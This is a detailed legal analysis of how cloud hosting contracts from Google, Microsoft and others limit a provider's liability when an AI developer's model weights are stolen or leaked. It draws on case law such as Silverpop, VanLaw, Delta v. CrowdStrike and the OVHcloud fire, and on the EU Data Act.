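A developer relying on this exception must show that the law protects its weights and that the host itself infringed that protection. If the host only failed to secure the weights, the developer must also show that such a failure can count as infringement.

The law probably protects model weights as a trade secret. American trade secret law covers information that has economic value because others don't know it, as long as the owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. Weights worth billions seem to meet the first condition easily. To contest the second, the host's lawyers would look for careless staff, missing encryption and copies in too many places. Putting the weights on someone else's computers shouldn't by itself defeat the claim, at least where the host has agreed to keep them confidential. Google's confidentiality clause therefore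 has some use, even though breaching it doesn't lift the limits on liability.

Copyright is a less reliable basis. American law protects works of human authorship, but an automated training process sets the numbers in a model, and a court might or might not find enough human choice in that process. Google's definition of intellectual property rights makes the question less important because it includes rights under "patent, copyright, trade secret, trademark and moral rights laws". Google could object that people "misappropriate" a trade secret rather than "infringe" it, but then the words "trade secret" in the definition would have no effect in section 12.3.

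Microsoft's liability clause in the 2019 agreement doesn't specify which intellectual property rights it refers to. Elsewhere in the contract, Microsoft promises to defend customers against claims that its products infringe a patent, copyright or trademark or make "unlawful use" of a trade secret. The separate wording for trade secrets probably reflects the different verbs that lawyers use, though it could suggest that Microsoft regards them as a separate category. The word "violation" in the liability clause is broad enough to cover both infringement and unlawful use.

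The next step, showing that the host itself infringed, is much harder. Google's exception covers a party's liability for "its infringement", and Microsoft's covers violation of "the other's" rights, so both concern what one party does to the other. The clearest case, which neither version of the test case involves, would be a host that used the weights for its own benefit. For example, Google develops frontier models that compete with its customers' models, and the exception would clearly apply if its researchers ran or studied a customer's weights to improve Google's own models.

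In version A, an employee of the host has at least committed misappropriation under trade secret law, because he took the weights by improper means. The question is whether the law treats his act as the host's. American courts generally hold employers liable for wrongs that employees commit within the scope of their work. The developer would argue that the employee acted at work with his employer's tools, and that insider theft is a known risk of running a cloud business. The host would reply, as AWS would, that he was acting for himself, and employers often win on that ground. The developer's position would be much stronger if a manager knew of the copying, or if the host kept the copy after learning of it.

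Google's promise to "ensure" that its staff use confidential information properly makes it liable in contract for the employee's misappropriation, but doesn't make that misappropriation Google's own infringement. The developer could argue that because Google guarantees its employees' conduct, their infringement should count as its own. A court might be sympathetic, but the drafters included infringement among the unlimited liabilities and left out confidentiality, and this argument would largely erase that distinction.

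In version B, an outsider acquired the secret, and the host was a victim of the same break-in. To bring the host within the exception, the developer would have to argue that careless security amounts to "disclosing" the weights. Trade secret law prohibits disclosure by someone with a duty of secrecy, and a host has such a duty, at least under Google's contract. But disclosure ordinarily means an act of revealing something. A warehouse that forgets to lock its gate has failed its customers, yet few people would say it handed the goods to the burglar. Copyright law doesn't help the developer much either, since the intruder made the copy.

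The developer could still argue from the facts. If the host knew that an intruder had access to the weights and left the access open for weeks, a court might regard its conduct as closer to permission than neglect. If the host published the weights by mistake, for example by setting a private storage folder to public, it would still have revealed them by its own act. The wording of the contracts doesn't decide these cases, which fall between the two versions.

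### The test case under Google's and Microsoft's terms

The table uses the 2019 Microsoft agreement. It assumes that the developer proves a breach and its losses, and that its $30 million of cleanup costs count as direct damages.

| What the court decides | Google | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|
| The limits apply in full | $30 million | $30 million |
| The fall in the weights' value is a direct loss that the exclusions don't cover | $10 billion | $50 million or $10 billion |
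| The intellectual-property exception lifts the cap and the exclusions | $20.03 billion | $20.03 billion |

In version B, the developer would probably recover the $30 million under either contract. The intellectual-property argument probably fails, so the developer's best hope of recovering more is to persuade the court that the weights' lost value counts as direct damages. Its prospects are better under Google's terms, because Google doesn't exclude loss of business information and clearly counts all the platform fees toward its cap. As with AWS, the developer could recover less than $30 million if the court treated the cost of investigators as incidental damages, which both companies exclude.

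Under Version A, the host could owe $30 million or $20.03 billion, depending on whether the employee's theft counts as the host's own infringement. The host would probably win if the employee acted alone. But even a one-in-ten chance of winning the larger amount would be worth about $2 billion to the developer, so the host would have a strong reason to settle.

Microsoft has one more argument under the 2019 agreement. Section 6 puts the cap under "Limitation" and the ban on lost profits under "Exclusion", and the exceptions apply to "the limits of liability in this Section". Microsoft could argue that a violation of intellectual property rights lifts the cap but not the exclusion, which would leave the developer with $30 million even if it won every other point. The developer would reply that an exclusion is also a limit, that the whole section is titled "Limitation of liability", and that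 the exception would be nearly worthless without lost profits, the usual loss from such violations. The developer's reading is more natural. Google's terms avoid the problem because section 12.3 provides that nothing in the agreement "excludes or limits" the listed liabilities.

A few words in a negotiated contract would remove most of this doubt. A developer could ask the host to treat any copying of the developer's weights by the host's staff as the host's own infringement, or to add security failures involving weights to the list of unlimited liabilities. Under Google's terms, a signed order form prevails over the main agreement, so the parties could make the change there and leave the main agreement as it is. The host's lawyers would recognize that the change might expose the host to $20 billion in liability.

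## Silverpop v. Leading Market Technologies: is the lost value of leaked data a direct loss?

Google's and Microsoft's cloud contracts don't expressly exclude damages for the value of a customer's content, so a developer whose weights leaked could claim the weights' lost value as a direct loss. But the US Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit rejected a similar claim over a leaked mailing list in *Silverpop Systems, Inc. v. Leading Market Technologies, Inc.* (2016).

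Silverpop ran Engage, a web tool for sending marketing emails. Leading Market Technologies (LMT), whose software was called MarketBrowser, signed up in January 2005. LMT uploaded advertisements and recipients' email addresses to Engage. By November 2010 Silverpop was storing the addresses of 495,591 MarketBrowser users. That month hackers broke in and reached the data of 110 of Silverpop's 1,500 customers, including LMT. They created export files, but Silverpop could not confirm that anyone had taken the files out of its system.

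LMT kept using the service for a few months without paying, until Silverpop cut it off. Silverpop then sued for the unpaid fees and asked the court to declare that LMT had suffered no loss, or only consequential loss, which the contract excluded. LMT counterclaimed for negligence and breach of contract. It argued that no reasonable business would buy a list that hackers had accessed, so the list's sale value had fallen to zero.

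A federal district court in Georgia ruled for Silverpop in 2014 without a trial. The appeals court affirmed in one sentence and attached the lower court's order to explain why. It marked the opinion "do not publish", so later courts may find it persuasive but don't have to follow it.

### Why the negligence claim failed

LMT's expert criticised Silverpop's intrusion detection but offered no evidence of what companies in that industry ordinarily did, so the court could not find that Silverpop had fallen below the industry standard. A developer suing over leaked weights would need the same kind of evidence, which may be hard to find because few companies guard anything comparable.

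The court also relied on the economic loss rule, under which a contracting party that suffers purely financial loss must generally sue under the contract. Georgia makes an exception for damage to property outside the contract, and LMT argued that its list was such property. The court replied that Silverpop's only duty to protect the list came from the contract's confidentiality clause.

This reasoning could weaken the argument that a negligence claim would escape the AWS cap, because AWS would answer that any duty to guard the weights came from the agreement. A claim for misuse of trade secrets is less vulnerable to this objection because a statute creates the duty, but the customer would have to prove more than carelessness by the host.

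### What the customer had paid for

On the contract claim, the court assumed in LMT's favour that the list was confidential and had lost all its sale value. It then reasoned as follows:

1. Direct damages compensate for "the value of the very performance promised". Consequential damages compensate for additional losses that the breach causes.
2. Silverpop had promised an email-marketing service. It needed the list to provide that service, but the list's safe storage "was not the purpose of the agreement".
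3. LMT's direct loss was therefore the lost value of the marketing service, for example the money it had paid for it.
4. The fall in the list's sale value was a separate loss. It would not naturally follow from a breach of the agreement in general, only from a breach of the confidentiality clause.
5. The loss was therefore consequential, and section 10.1 of the contract excluded it.

Section 10.2 of the contract capped Silverpop's liability at 12 months' fees but provided that "this damages limitation" did not apply to breaches of the confidentiality section. The court held that this carve-out lifted the cap but left the exclusion in section 10.1 intact. Microsoft could cite this ruling to support its similar argument about the exceptions in its 2019 agreement, although their wording is broader.

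LMT also argued that the exclusion had lapsed when the contract ended. The court disagreed, partly because LMT's rights had become fixed at the time of the breach. The exclusion would probably also still apply to a developer that leaves its host after a leak.

The fourth step is the weakest. Under *Hadley v. Baxendale*, direct loss is what naturally follows from the kind of breach that occurred, and the natural result of breaking a promise of secrecy is that the secret loses value. The court asked instead what would follow from a breach of any clause. On that test, hardly any loss peculiar to a confidentiality clause could be direct. The court's approach does make commercial sense, since a company that sells a cheap email tool doesn't expect to insure the value of every list its customers upload.

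*Recent case highlights the dangers of consequential damage waivers in IT contracts* (Data Protection Report, 2016) describes the exclusion as barring all damages from the breach. That is too broad, because the court accepted that the contract allowed direct damages, and LMT's claim was for the list's sale value. The Eleventh Circuit drew the same distinction in *Sweet Additions v. Meelunie* (2025), a dispute over a sales contract, and held that a similar clause barred only consequential and related damages. Still, the article warns that the *Silverpop* reasoning could apply to almost any breach of data that a customer gives an IT vendor.

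### Weights on rented computers

A host would compare model weights to LMT's list. The developer pays for computing, and the host holds the weights only because the chips can't run the model without them. On this view, the direct loss is the difference in value between the secure service the developer paid for and the less secure one it received, and the loss of the weights' value is consequential. If customers would pay 2% less for hosting with known security flaws, the developer in the test case could claim $200 million in direct damages for a year's service.

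The developer has better arguments if the thief copied the weights from a storage service, because the customer buys that service to store files. The host could reply that it sold storage that keeps files intact and available, and that secrecy was an incidental promise. That seems a poor description of a service customers use for private files, and few would pay for storage that anyone could read.

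A negotiated contract might also differ from LMT's, which had only a general confidentiality clause binding both sides. If a lab pays extra for vetted staff, separate buildings and tests of the host's defences, it has a good case that security was part of the main bargain, especially if the contract prices security separately.

### If safekeeping is the purpose

Under the court's reasoning, the result should change if the developer hires a company solely to guard a copy of its weights, because safekeeping is then the promised performance. The developer would still have to show that the value of safekeeping means the value of the weights, not just the fee for guarding them.

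LMT relied on an earlier Georgia case in which an insurer had to pay for the fall in value of a mould-damaged building. The *Silverpop* court found the case unhelpful because the insurer had agreed to pay for physical damage. A custodian of model weights could say that the case doesn't apply to it either, because it promises to take care of the weights rather than to pay for their loss. The developer would answer that a warehouse ordinarily owes the value of goods it loses through carelessness. The warehouse comparison seems closer, and the developer would probably recover the weights' market value. Lost profits on its particular customer contracts would be harder to recover.

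The case is less certain when one company holds the encryption keys to a customer's files and another stores the files. If a thief steals the key and then the encrypted weights, the key-holder will argue that it never had the weights and that the loss also required someone else's failure. The developer will argue that the key's only value is in protecting the file. The outcome could depend on how the contract describes the service, so the developer should have the weights named in the contract as the material the key protects.

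Even a contract for safekeeping wouldn't help the developer if it excluded the loss by name, as AWS's terms do. The parties can also agree in the developer's favour that certain losses are direct, as CoreWeave did in its contracts with OpenAI and Meta.

### When lost profits are direct

*Biotronik*, the New York stent case, counted the distributor's lost resale profits as direct damages, but it is consistent with *Silverpop* because both courts asked what the contract was for. Resale was the purpose of the stent contract, whereas in *Silverpop* storing the list was only a step in sending emails.

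The distributor claimed about $85 million. Two lower courts ruled against it, although the exclusion in its contract didn't mention lost profits. The New York Court of Appeals reversed them by four votes to three. The distributor paid the manufacturer 61% of its net sales when it sold directly and 75% when it sold through affiliates. Because both sides' income depended on resale, the majority thought the arrangement was closer to a joint venture than to an ordinary sale.

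The dissenters replied that the distributor's profits came from its own contracts with customers, at prices it negotiated with them. Lost profits had been direct in the two main earlier cases because the injured party claimed money that the breaching party had agreed to pay it. The stent manufacturer had never agreed to pay the distributor for its sales.

If a host resells a developer's model and shares the revenue with the developer, the developer's lost share is money the host agreed to pay, so even the dissenters might treat it as direct damages. If a quarter of the $20 billion in the test case would have come through the host's sales, the developer could claim $5 billion as direct damages. The host would answer that it promised a share only of sales it actually made, and that the leak breached the hosting contract, not the resale contract.

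Jones Day's *New York's High Court* (2014) found it unclear how broadly lower courts would apply *Biotronik*. Torys' *New York Court Explains When Lost Profits Are Recoverable* (2014) notes that drafters can avoid this uncertainty by expressly excluding lost profits. AWS, Google and Microsoft all do so.

### Whether the training cost is wasted spending

In the English dispute between the insurer CIS General and IBM, a claim for wasted spending survived an exclusion of lost profits, which suggests that a developer could try the same claim. According to *Court of Appeal awards Soteria significant damages IBM case*, by the insurer's solicitors, Addleshaw Goddard, the appeal raised the award from about £13 million, for delays, to about £80.5 million before interest and costs.

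The trial judge's view that wasted spending was lost profit in another form had some basis, because English courts let a claimant recover its spending on the presumption that it would have earned the money back if the other side had performed. Radcliffe's *Resolving Exclusion Confusion* explains that the Court of Appeal accepted this presumption but denied that it made claims for wasted spending and lost profit the same. According to MMTA, a metals trade association, the judges also saw a practical difference, because lost profits are hard to estimate in advance, whereas a party can add up what it has spent.

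Google's exclusion closely resembles IBM's and, like AWS's, doesn't mention wasted spending. A developer might therefore try to claim its $2 billion training cost, but it would face three obstacles.

3VB's *Michael Lazarus and Adam Kramer QC appeared on opposing sides* describes the claim as covering costs incurred in reliance on the contract, so a developer that trained its model elsewhere and later moved it to the host could not easily include the $2 billion. English law isn't completely strict about timing, though. In *Anglia Television v Reed*, a broadcaster recovered money it had spent on a film before it signed the actor, who then withdrew. But the broadcaster had to abandon the film, whereas a developer can go on selling its model.

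That difference is also the main reason to doubt that the spending was wasted. The developer may already have earned back much of the cost, and it could claim at most the part that the leak prevents it from earning back.

The host can also rebut the presumption by showing that the developer would have lost money on the model anyway. A lab that sells access below cost, or replaces its models every few months, might struggle to counter this argument. Its own forecast of $20 billion in profits would help, but the host could also use the forecast to argue that the claim was really for the excluded profits.

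In the United States, a claimant can likewise often seek wasted spending instead of lost profits, but a clause that excludes consequential damages raises the *Silverpop* problem again, because the training cost isn't the value of anything the host promised to provide. A developer has a stronger claim for smaller sums it spent because of the contract, such as the cost of adapting its software to the host's chips. That work would be wasted if the developer had to leave the host after the leak.

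### Cleanup costs and the Blackbaud ruling

Recent litigation against Blackbaud, a company that stores donor records for charities and schools, raised the question of whether cleanup costs are a direct loss. In 2020 an attacker stole files concerning more than 13,000 of its customers. Some customers hired investigators and lawyers, notified donors and paid for credit monitoring. Their insurers covered much of the cost and sued Blackbaud to recover it.

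Blackbaud's contracts were governed by New York law, excluded consequential damages, and capped its liability at the greater of $25,000 or six months' fees. Travelers, one of the insurers, sought about $2.1 million, or roughly $27,000 for each of the 78 customers it had insured. The average claim was close to the minimum cap, so the exclusion mattered far more than the cap. Blackbaud argued that the expenses were consequential, while the insurers argued that they were direct and that the exclusion was unenforceable in any case.

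In April 2025 a Delaware trial judge dismissed *Travelers Casualty and Surety Company of America v. Blackbaud, Inc* without deciding that dispute (Miller, 2025). The judge held that the insurers had not given enough facts about each customer or connected the expenses to a breach of any contract term. The Delaware Supreme Court reversed in February 2026. Chief Justice Seitz (2026) wrote that the insurers had alleged enough to proceed, and that Blackbaud could later seek judgment on any losses that the contracts capped or did not cover. Hosts therefore can't count on getting such a case dismissed at the outset, but the ruling doesn't settle whether cleanup costs are direct losses.

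The Blackbaud contracts also contained a promise that may matter more to developers than how a loss is labeled. Blackbaud had agreed to make commercially reasonable efforts to "mitigate any negative consequences resulting directly" from a security breach. If a host promises to investigate a leak and doesn't, the customer's cost of hiring someone else to do it should count as a direct loss even under *Silverpop*, because it replaces a promised service. Miller refused to read Blackbaud's promise as a duty to investigate for every customer, since the duty would then have applied even to breaches that were not Blackbaud's fault. A developer would be better protected by a clause that expressly requires the host to investigate any leak of the weights and pay for the work.

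## Three rulings that test liability limits: VanLaw, CrowdStrike and OVHcloud

The rulings on leaked data and lost profits depended mostly on the contracts' wording. But a court can refuse to enforce even a clearly worded liability limit if the company relying on it behaved badly enough or the customer had no chance to negotiate. Three recent disputes over a barbecue sauce, an airline's crashed computers and a burnt data centre test those grounds. None involves stolen model weights, but a developer trying to recover more than its cleanup costs would rely on the same rules.

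### Deliberate harm: the VanLaw case

New England Country Foods (NECF), a Vermont company, began selling a barbecue sauce to the grocery chain Trader Joe's in 1999. In 2015 it hired VanLaw Food Products to make and ship the sauce, under a three-year contract that prohibited VanLaw from reverse-engineering it. NECF alleged that as the contract neared its end, VanLaw secretly promised Trader Joe's that it would copy the sauce and sell it to the chain directly. Trader Joe's then dropped NECF. VanLaw never managed to copy the sauce, and the product disappeared from the shelves.

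NECF sued for $6 million in lost profits and punitive damages. The contract excluded lost profits and capped each side's liability at two years' revenue from the products. A federal judge dismissed the case because the contract excluded the only kind of loss NECF had suffered.

Section 1668 of California's Civil Code invalidates contracts that "exempt anyone from responsibility for his own fraud, or willful injury" to another's person or property. The judge thought the section covered only complete releases, and NECF's contract left some remedies in place. NECF appealed, and the appeals court asked the California Supreme Court whether a partial limit on liability could also be invalid.

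In *New England Country Foods, LLC v. VanLaw Food Products, Inc* (Liu, 2025), all seven justices agreed that the statute bars contracts from limiting liability for wilful injury, even in part. The court reasoned that a company freed from part of its liability is still exempt from some responsibility, and that the statute covers contracts that do this "directly or indirectly". The legislature had not meant to let companies negotiate "how much they are willing to pay to inflict willful injury". VanLaw asked for a case-by-case approach that would spare clauses negotiated between businesses, but the court refused. Neither the cap nor the exclusion can therefore limit liability for wilful injury, even if expert lawyers negotiated them.

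The court also held that section 1668 doesn't apply to a plain breach of contract, even a deliberate one. If a host promised that two employees would approve every access to the weights, then dropped the rule to save money, the limits would stand unless the developer could show a wrong that exists independently of the contract, such as misappropriation of a trade secret. VanLaw argued that NECF's claims only alleged a breach of the promise not to reverse-engineer, but the court assumed without deciding that they met this test.

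California law governs most of Google's contracts with American customers, so the ruling gives those customers a way around the limits that doesn't depend on the word "infringement" in section 12.3 of Google's terms.

Section 1668 also covers a "violation of law, whether willful or negligent". Liu cites an earlier case in which a court struck down an exclusion of damages for breach of a welfare statute. If a host carelessly leaked a developer's weights, the developer might therefore look for a law the host had broken. This seems unlikely to help much, because American data security laws mostly protect personal information, and weights are not personal information in the ordinary sense.

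### Gross negligence: Delta v. CrowdStrike

On 19 July 2024 the cybersecurity company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty software update that crashed more than eight million Windows computers. Delta Air Lines was the worst-hit airline, and its disruption lasted five days, according to AirlineGeeks' *Judge Says Delta Can Sue Company Linked to 2024 Computer Outage*. Delta cancelled 7,000 flights and put its lost revenue and extra costs at $550 million, though Gizmodo subtracts $50 million that the airline saved on fuel. Delta sued CrowdStrike in a Georgia state court that October.

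CrowdStrike relies on a cap in its contract. Its lawyer, Michael Carlinsky, told The Register that he expected the court to cap Delta's claims in the single-digit millions or find them meritless. Even $9 million would be less than 2% of the loss Delta claims.

CrowdStrike asked the court to dismiss eight of Delta's nine counts, as CRN's *CrowdStrike Seeks Dismissal For Most Of Delta Lawsuit Claims* reported. On 16 May 2025 Judge Kelly Lee Ellerbe let Delta pursue much of its case, including the gross negligence claim, according to Reuters' *Delta can sue CrowdStrike over computer outage that caused 7,000 canceled flights* (2025). She also allowed a claim of computer trespass, which means interfering with someone's computer without authority. She rejected the claims of fraud, product liability and deceptive business practices, according to Transportation Today's *Georgia judge dismantles most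 of Delta’s $500M lawsuit against CrowdStrike*.

Delta supported its gross negligence claim by alleging that CrowdStrike would have found the error if it had tested the update on a single computer. A public statement by CrowdStrike's president that the company did something "horribly wrong" also supported the claim, and the judge quoted it, according to CRN's *5 Things To Watch In Delta’s Lawsuit Against CrowdStrike*.

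Transportation Today reads the ruling as suggesting that the contract will cap any damages, which may be right for an ordinary breach of contract. But the VanLaw opinion quotes a Georgia appeals court that refused to apply a limit on negligence liability to "wilful and wanton conduct", and Georgia courts have generally treated gross negligence the same way. Georgia law defines gross negligence as a failure to take even the slight care that an inattentive person of common sense would take. Delta could recover hundreds of millions of dollars if it proves gross negligence, but only a few million if it proves ordinary carelessness.

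The ruling decided only which claims could go forward. Under Georgia's rules, a judge can't dismiss a lawsuit this early unless the claimant certainly could not succeed. Delta therefore still had to prove that CrowdStrike was grossly negligent, and the effect of the cap remained open. The customer in *Silverpop* also sued under Georgia law, and its negligence claim failed at a later stage for lack of evidence about industry standards. CrowdStrike can also argue that Delta made its own losses worse. ASIS International, a professional association for security managers, notes that CrowdStrike and Microsoft criticised Delta for refusing offers of help. A host would make the same argument about a careless developer.

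### New York's narrower tests

Companies outside New York often choose its law for large contracts. The state's leading case on gross negligence is *Sommer v. Federal Signal* (1992). A company that monitored fire alarms failed to pass on signals from a Manhattan skyscraper, apparently because its dispatcher had misunderstood a phone call about the system, and the fire spread. The New York Court of Appeals held that a company can't use a contract to shield itself from damages for gross negligence. The rule applies both to clauses that remove all liability and to those that limit it to a nominal sum.

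However, the court set a high standard for defeating a liability limit in a commercial contract. The conduct must "smack of intentional wrongdoing" or show reckless indifference to the rights of others. The court still thought a trial should decide whether the alarm company's conduct met that standard.

In *Sommer*, the court also let the building's owner sue for negligence instead of breach of contract, partly because fire alarms affect the public and a failure can be catastrophic. A developer could make the same argument about a frontier model whose theft might endanger people outside the contract. The comparison has some force, but New York already regulated fire alarm companies closely, and a host could reply that it has no comparable regulatory duties.

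The word "nominal" could cause the developer more trouble. In the *Part 60 Put-Back Litigation* (2020), a dispute over mortgage investments, the New York Court of Appeals held that in a claim for breach of contract, gross negligence defeats only clauses that remove liability entirely or leave a nominal sum. In the test case, a cap equal to the $50 million in storage fees is about 0.25% of the loss. The developer would call that nominal, and the host would answer that $50 million is a large sum. A cap of $10 billion is clearly not nominal, but if the contract also excluded lost profits, the host could still owe only the $30 million cleanup cost. The developer would therefore ask the court to consider the two clauses together and judge them by how much the developer could recover.

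New York courts also read "willful" narrowly in contracts. In *Metropolitan Life v. Noble Lowndes* (1994), a software supplier abandoned a project because finishing it would have cost too much. The contract excluded consequential damages except those arising from the supplier's "willful acts or gross negligence". The court held that "willful acts" covered only truly harmful conduct close to a deliberate wrong, not an intentional refusal to perform out of financial self-interest. The ruling would help a host that knowingly cut its security budget, although a developer could still argue that the cuts were reckless enough to be gross negligence.

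An older New York case would help a developer if courts extended it to data. In *I.C.C. Metals v. Municipal Warehouse* (1980), a warehouse could not return a customer's valuable metal and blamed theft without enough evidence. The court treated the unexplained loss as if the warehouse had taken the metal itself, so the warehouse could not rely on its very low liability limit. A cloud host also holds nearly all the evidence about how a theft happened. But the rule covers goods that a warehouse fails to return, and a host can still return the file after a theft. To extend the rule, a court would have to decide that failing to keep data secret is comparable to failing to return goods.

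### Imposed terms: Bati Courtage v. OVHcloud

French law gives customers another argument, which doesn't require them to show that the provider behaved especially badly. France Bati Courtage runs a franchise network for home renovation brokers and does nearly all its business through its websites. It rented a virtual server from OVH, the French cloud company now called OVHcloud, and paid extra for automatic backups. On 10 March 2021 a fire destroyed one of OVH's data centres in Strasbourg. The fire began in rooms that held batteries and backup power equipment, according to BEA-RI, the French bureau that investigates industrial accidents. France Bati Courtage expected to restore its sites from the backups, but on 3 April OVH told it that they had burned too, because OVH had kept them in the same building.

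The customer claimed about €6.48 million. OVH's general terms limited its liability to the lower of the customer's direct loss and six months' fees for the affected services, a cap that OVH calculated as €1,800.48. In *SAS France Bati Courtage / SAS OVH* (2023), the commercial court in Lille (Tribunal de commerce de Lille Métropole) first rejected the claim that OVH had committed *faute lourde*, the French counterpart of gross negligence. The court found it surprising that OVH used recycled shipping containers with no automatic fire extinguishers, but it found that the customer had not shown that this broke any rule or contributed to the damage.

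The court nevertheless found OVH in breach. The contract required backup storage to be "physically isolated" from the main server. OVH argued that this allowed a copy in the same data centre, but the court disagreed because French courts interpret unclear standard contracts against the company that wrote them. OVH had promised only its best efforts, but it advertised 32 data centres, so it had the means to keep the backups elsewhere.

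OVH also invoked a clause excusing it from liability for unforeseeable events, including fires. Article 1170 of the French Civil Code strikes out any clause that deprives a party's essential obligation of its substance. A backup is useful only after a disaster, so the court reasoned that excusing OVH whenever disaster struck would make the backup service useless to the customer. This reasoning would not have helped a customer that bought only hosting. In 2022, the same court had rejected another customer's claim over the same fire because that customer had not paid for backups.

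The court then struck out the liability limit under Article 1171, which removes any non-negotiable clause in a standard contract that creates a "significant imbalance" between the parties' rights and obligations. The judges held that OVH's limit shifted risk to the customer without giving it anything in return. OVH pointed to the low price of the service, but the court replied that the law doesn't let judges consider price when they assess imbalance.

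Even without the cap, the customer recovered only €94,102, plus €7,000 towards its legal costs. The court awarded €38,530 for a month's lost gross margin, €26,472 for lost website data, €20,000 for damage to the company's image and €9,100 for repairs. It refused to compensate losses forecast for 2022 and 2023 because they were uncertain. The award was about 1.5% of the claim. A developer whose $20 billion loss consists of future profits might also recover only a small fraction of it.

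OVH appealed this ruling and a similar one that awarded about €150,000 to another customer, Bluepad (Data Center Dynamics, *OVHcloud ordered to pay 250k to two customers who lost data*). In March 2023, before the appeal, the Paris bar association (Barreau de Paris, 2023) used the Bati Courtage ruling to illustrate how Article 1171 works.

The appeals court in Douai ruled on 24 April 2025. BTW Media's *The OVHcloud fire showed that data locality is not disaster separation* reports that the court agreed that OVH had broken its contract by failing to keep the backup available, and that the fire didn't excuse it. But the court rejected the complaint about where OVH had stored the backups, again found no gross fault, and upheld the liability limits. It cut the award to €1,800.48, roughly 0.03% of the customer's claim.

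A French claimant ordinarily recovers only foreseeable loss. Intentional fault removes the liability limit and also makes the party at fault pay for unforeseeable losses, according to a course note from the Université d'Orléans. A host that deliberately sold a developer's weights would have to pay the developer's full loss, however small the cap.

### The EU Data Act

The Data Act, the EU regulation on data access and use, has a rule similar to Article 1171. As adopted in 2023, its Article 13 frees a business from unfair terms imposed by another business. A term is always unfair if it excludes or limits the imposing party's liability for intentional acts or gross negligence. A term that "inappropriately" limits liability for other breaches is presumed unfair, so the provider has to justify it. The article covers contracts signed after 12 September 2025 and, from September 2027, older contracts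 that have no end date or run until at least January 2034.

A developer can use Article 13 only if it tried to negotiate the term and could not influence it. The provider has to prove that it didn't impose the term. A small startup that asks Google to raise its liability cap and is refused could therefore be better protected than a frontier lab that gets its cap doubled. The lab should keep a record of every request the provider turned down.

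It's less clear whether the article covers liability for stored data. It applies to terms about "liability and remedies for the breach or the termination of data related obligations", and a promise to guard files seems to be a data-related obligation. But the regulation's scope clause applies these rules to data that businesses access and use under a contract, and much of the rest of the article is about data sharing. A host could argue that it stores the weights without using them. The developer would answer that running the model on the host's chips is a use. The developer's argument seems slightly stronger for rented servers than for storage.

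### What the developer would have to prove

The table applies these rules to a developer that seeks more damages than the contract allows, after a theft by the host's employee (version A) or a break-in through careless security (version B).

| Law | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| California | A wilful wrong outside the contract that counts as the host's own | Gross negligence, and a duty outside the contract |
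| Georgia | Wilful misconduct by the host, or gross negligence in supervising the thief | A lack of even slight care |
| New York | Intentional wrongdoing by the host, or recklessness close to it | Recklessness close to intent and, in a contract claim, a limit that leaves only a nominal sum |
| France | Intentional or gross fault | Gross fault, or a non-negotiable clause that creates a significant imbalance |
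| EU Data Act, if it applies | An intentional act or gross negligence, and an imposed term | Gross negligence and an imposed term, or a term that limits liability inappropriately |

The theft in Version A was clearly intentional, but that may not make it the easier case, because section 1668 refers to a person's "own" wilful injury and the other laws raise the same question of whose intent counts. In California a developer could cite *Westlake Community Hospital*, a 1976 case that Liu discusses, in which the state's Supreme Court refused to enforce a release covering intentional wrongdoing by "the hospital or its staff". The host would reply that those staff were acting for the hospital when they removed a doctor's privileges, whereas the thief was betraying his employer.

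In California, an employer owes punitive damages for an employee's act only if a senior manager authorised or approved it, or knew the employee was unfit and consciously ignored the danger. A court might borrow that test. A developer would then have to find evidence that a senior manager ignored a warning about the thief, such as an earlier attempt to copy customer files.

The developer could avoid the question of intent by basing its claim on the host's own conduct. If one engineer could copy terabytes of a customer's data with no second approval and no alarm, the developer can argue that the host was grossly negligent in giving anyone that power. The claim then resembles version B, and the thief's motives matter much less.

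In version B, the developer needs a failure like the one Delta alleges, that CrowdStrike skipped a simple test. Leaving a storage folder open to the internet for months might qualify, and so might ignoring an alert that an intruder was already inside. In *Abacus Federal Savings Bank v. ADT* (2012), which followed a bank burglary, New York's highest court found the allegations of gross negligence sufficient because the bank's security companies had allegedly known for weeks that the equipment was faulty and had done nothing. A host that patched most of its systems but missed one would probably be safe, since that is ordinary negligence. An attack by a foreign intelligence service using an unknown flaw might not involve any negligence by the host.

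The evidence needed to meet these legal tests may be hard to get. NECF found VanLaw's emails only through a separate lawsuit over sriracha sauce, and Delta could use a public admission. A developer's case would depend on access logs and internal security reports that the host controls, so a right to inspect them after a leak could help the developer as much as a higher cap.

### Holding companies to their bargain

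Hosts can reply that courts usually enforce contracts between companies that had good legal advice, and that a customer could have paid for more protection. California's commercial code expressly lets businesses exclude consequential damages. In *Food Safety Net Services v. Eco Safe Systems* (2012), a California court enforced such an exclusion against claims for breach of contract and negligence.

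French courts often do the same. IAPP's *France data loss supplier’s liability is limited, court says* describes a company whose IT supplier erased its data during maintenance and then found that the backups were unusable. The court in Nanterre awarded the company €7,280, a year's fees, for a €150,000 loss because it found no gross negligence. France's highest civil court upheld a negotiated cap in a 2010 dispute between the car parts maker Faurecia and the software company Oracle, even though Oracle had failed to deliver the main thing it had promised. Faurecia had received a large discount, and the cap was not so low as to make Oracle's promise meaningless.

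This reply is stronger against a frontier developer than against almost any other customer. A lab that spends $10 billion a year with a host can't easily claim it had no chance to negotiate, which rules out Article 1171 and probably Article 13. A judge would also ask why a company with such a valuable asset had accepted a cap based on its storage bill.

Bargaining over the clause does not protect a host from liability for wilful harm, because the California court refused to make an exception for businesses that had done so. Agreeing to bear the risk of a host's mistakes is different from agreeing to let the host steal. Gross negligence falls between the two, but New York requires near-intentional wrongdoing to set such a clause aside, so the customer bears most of that risk.

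A developer can reduce the uncertainty by writing these exceptions into the contract, as CoreWeave's contracts with OpenAI and Meta do. Because of *Noble Lowndes*, the developer should also define them so that theft by the host's staff counts as the host's own wilful misconduct.

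## What large companies have negotiated with the hyperscalers

Large companies negotiate liability limits with the hyperscalers but usually keep the results private. The main exception is that US securities rules require a listed company to publish any contract on which its business substantially depends. The company may redact details that it treats as private and that aren't material to investors. Snap and Planet Labs published their contracts with Google under these rules, leaving most of the liability clauses unredacted.

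### Snap's contract with Google

Snap, the company behind Snapchat, signed a contract for about five years of Google's cloud services on 30 January 2017, shortly before it filed to list its shares. Under the take-or-pay terms of Google's *Order Form*, Snap agreed to spend at least $400 million a year, or about $2 billion in total, and to pay Google any shortfall.

Section 13.2 of Snap's contract with Google caps each side's liability at the fees for the previous 12 months or a redacted amount, whichever is less. Despite its size, Snap therefore got a cap no higher than the year's fees that Google's current online terms give any customer.

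Section 13.1 excludes lost revenues and all indirect, incidental and consequential damages. What Snap gained is in section 13.3, which lifts these limits for:

- breaches of confidentiality obligations
- violations of the other party's intellectual property rights
- indemnities
- gross negligence
- wilful misconduct
- the customer's payment obligations

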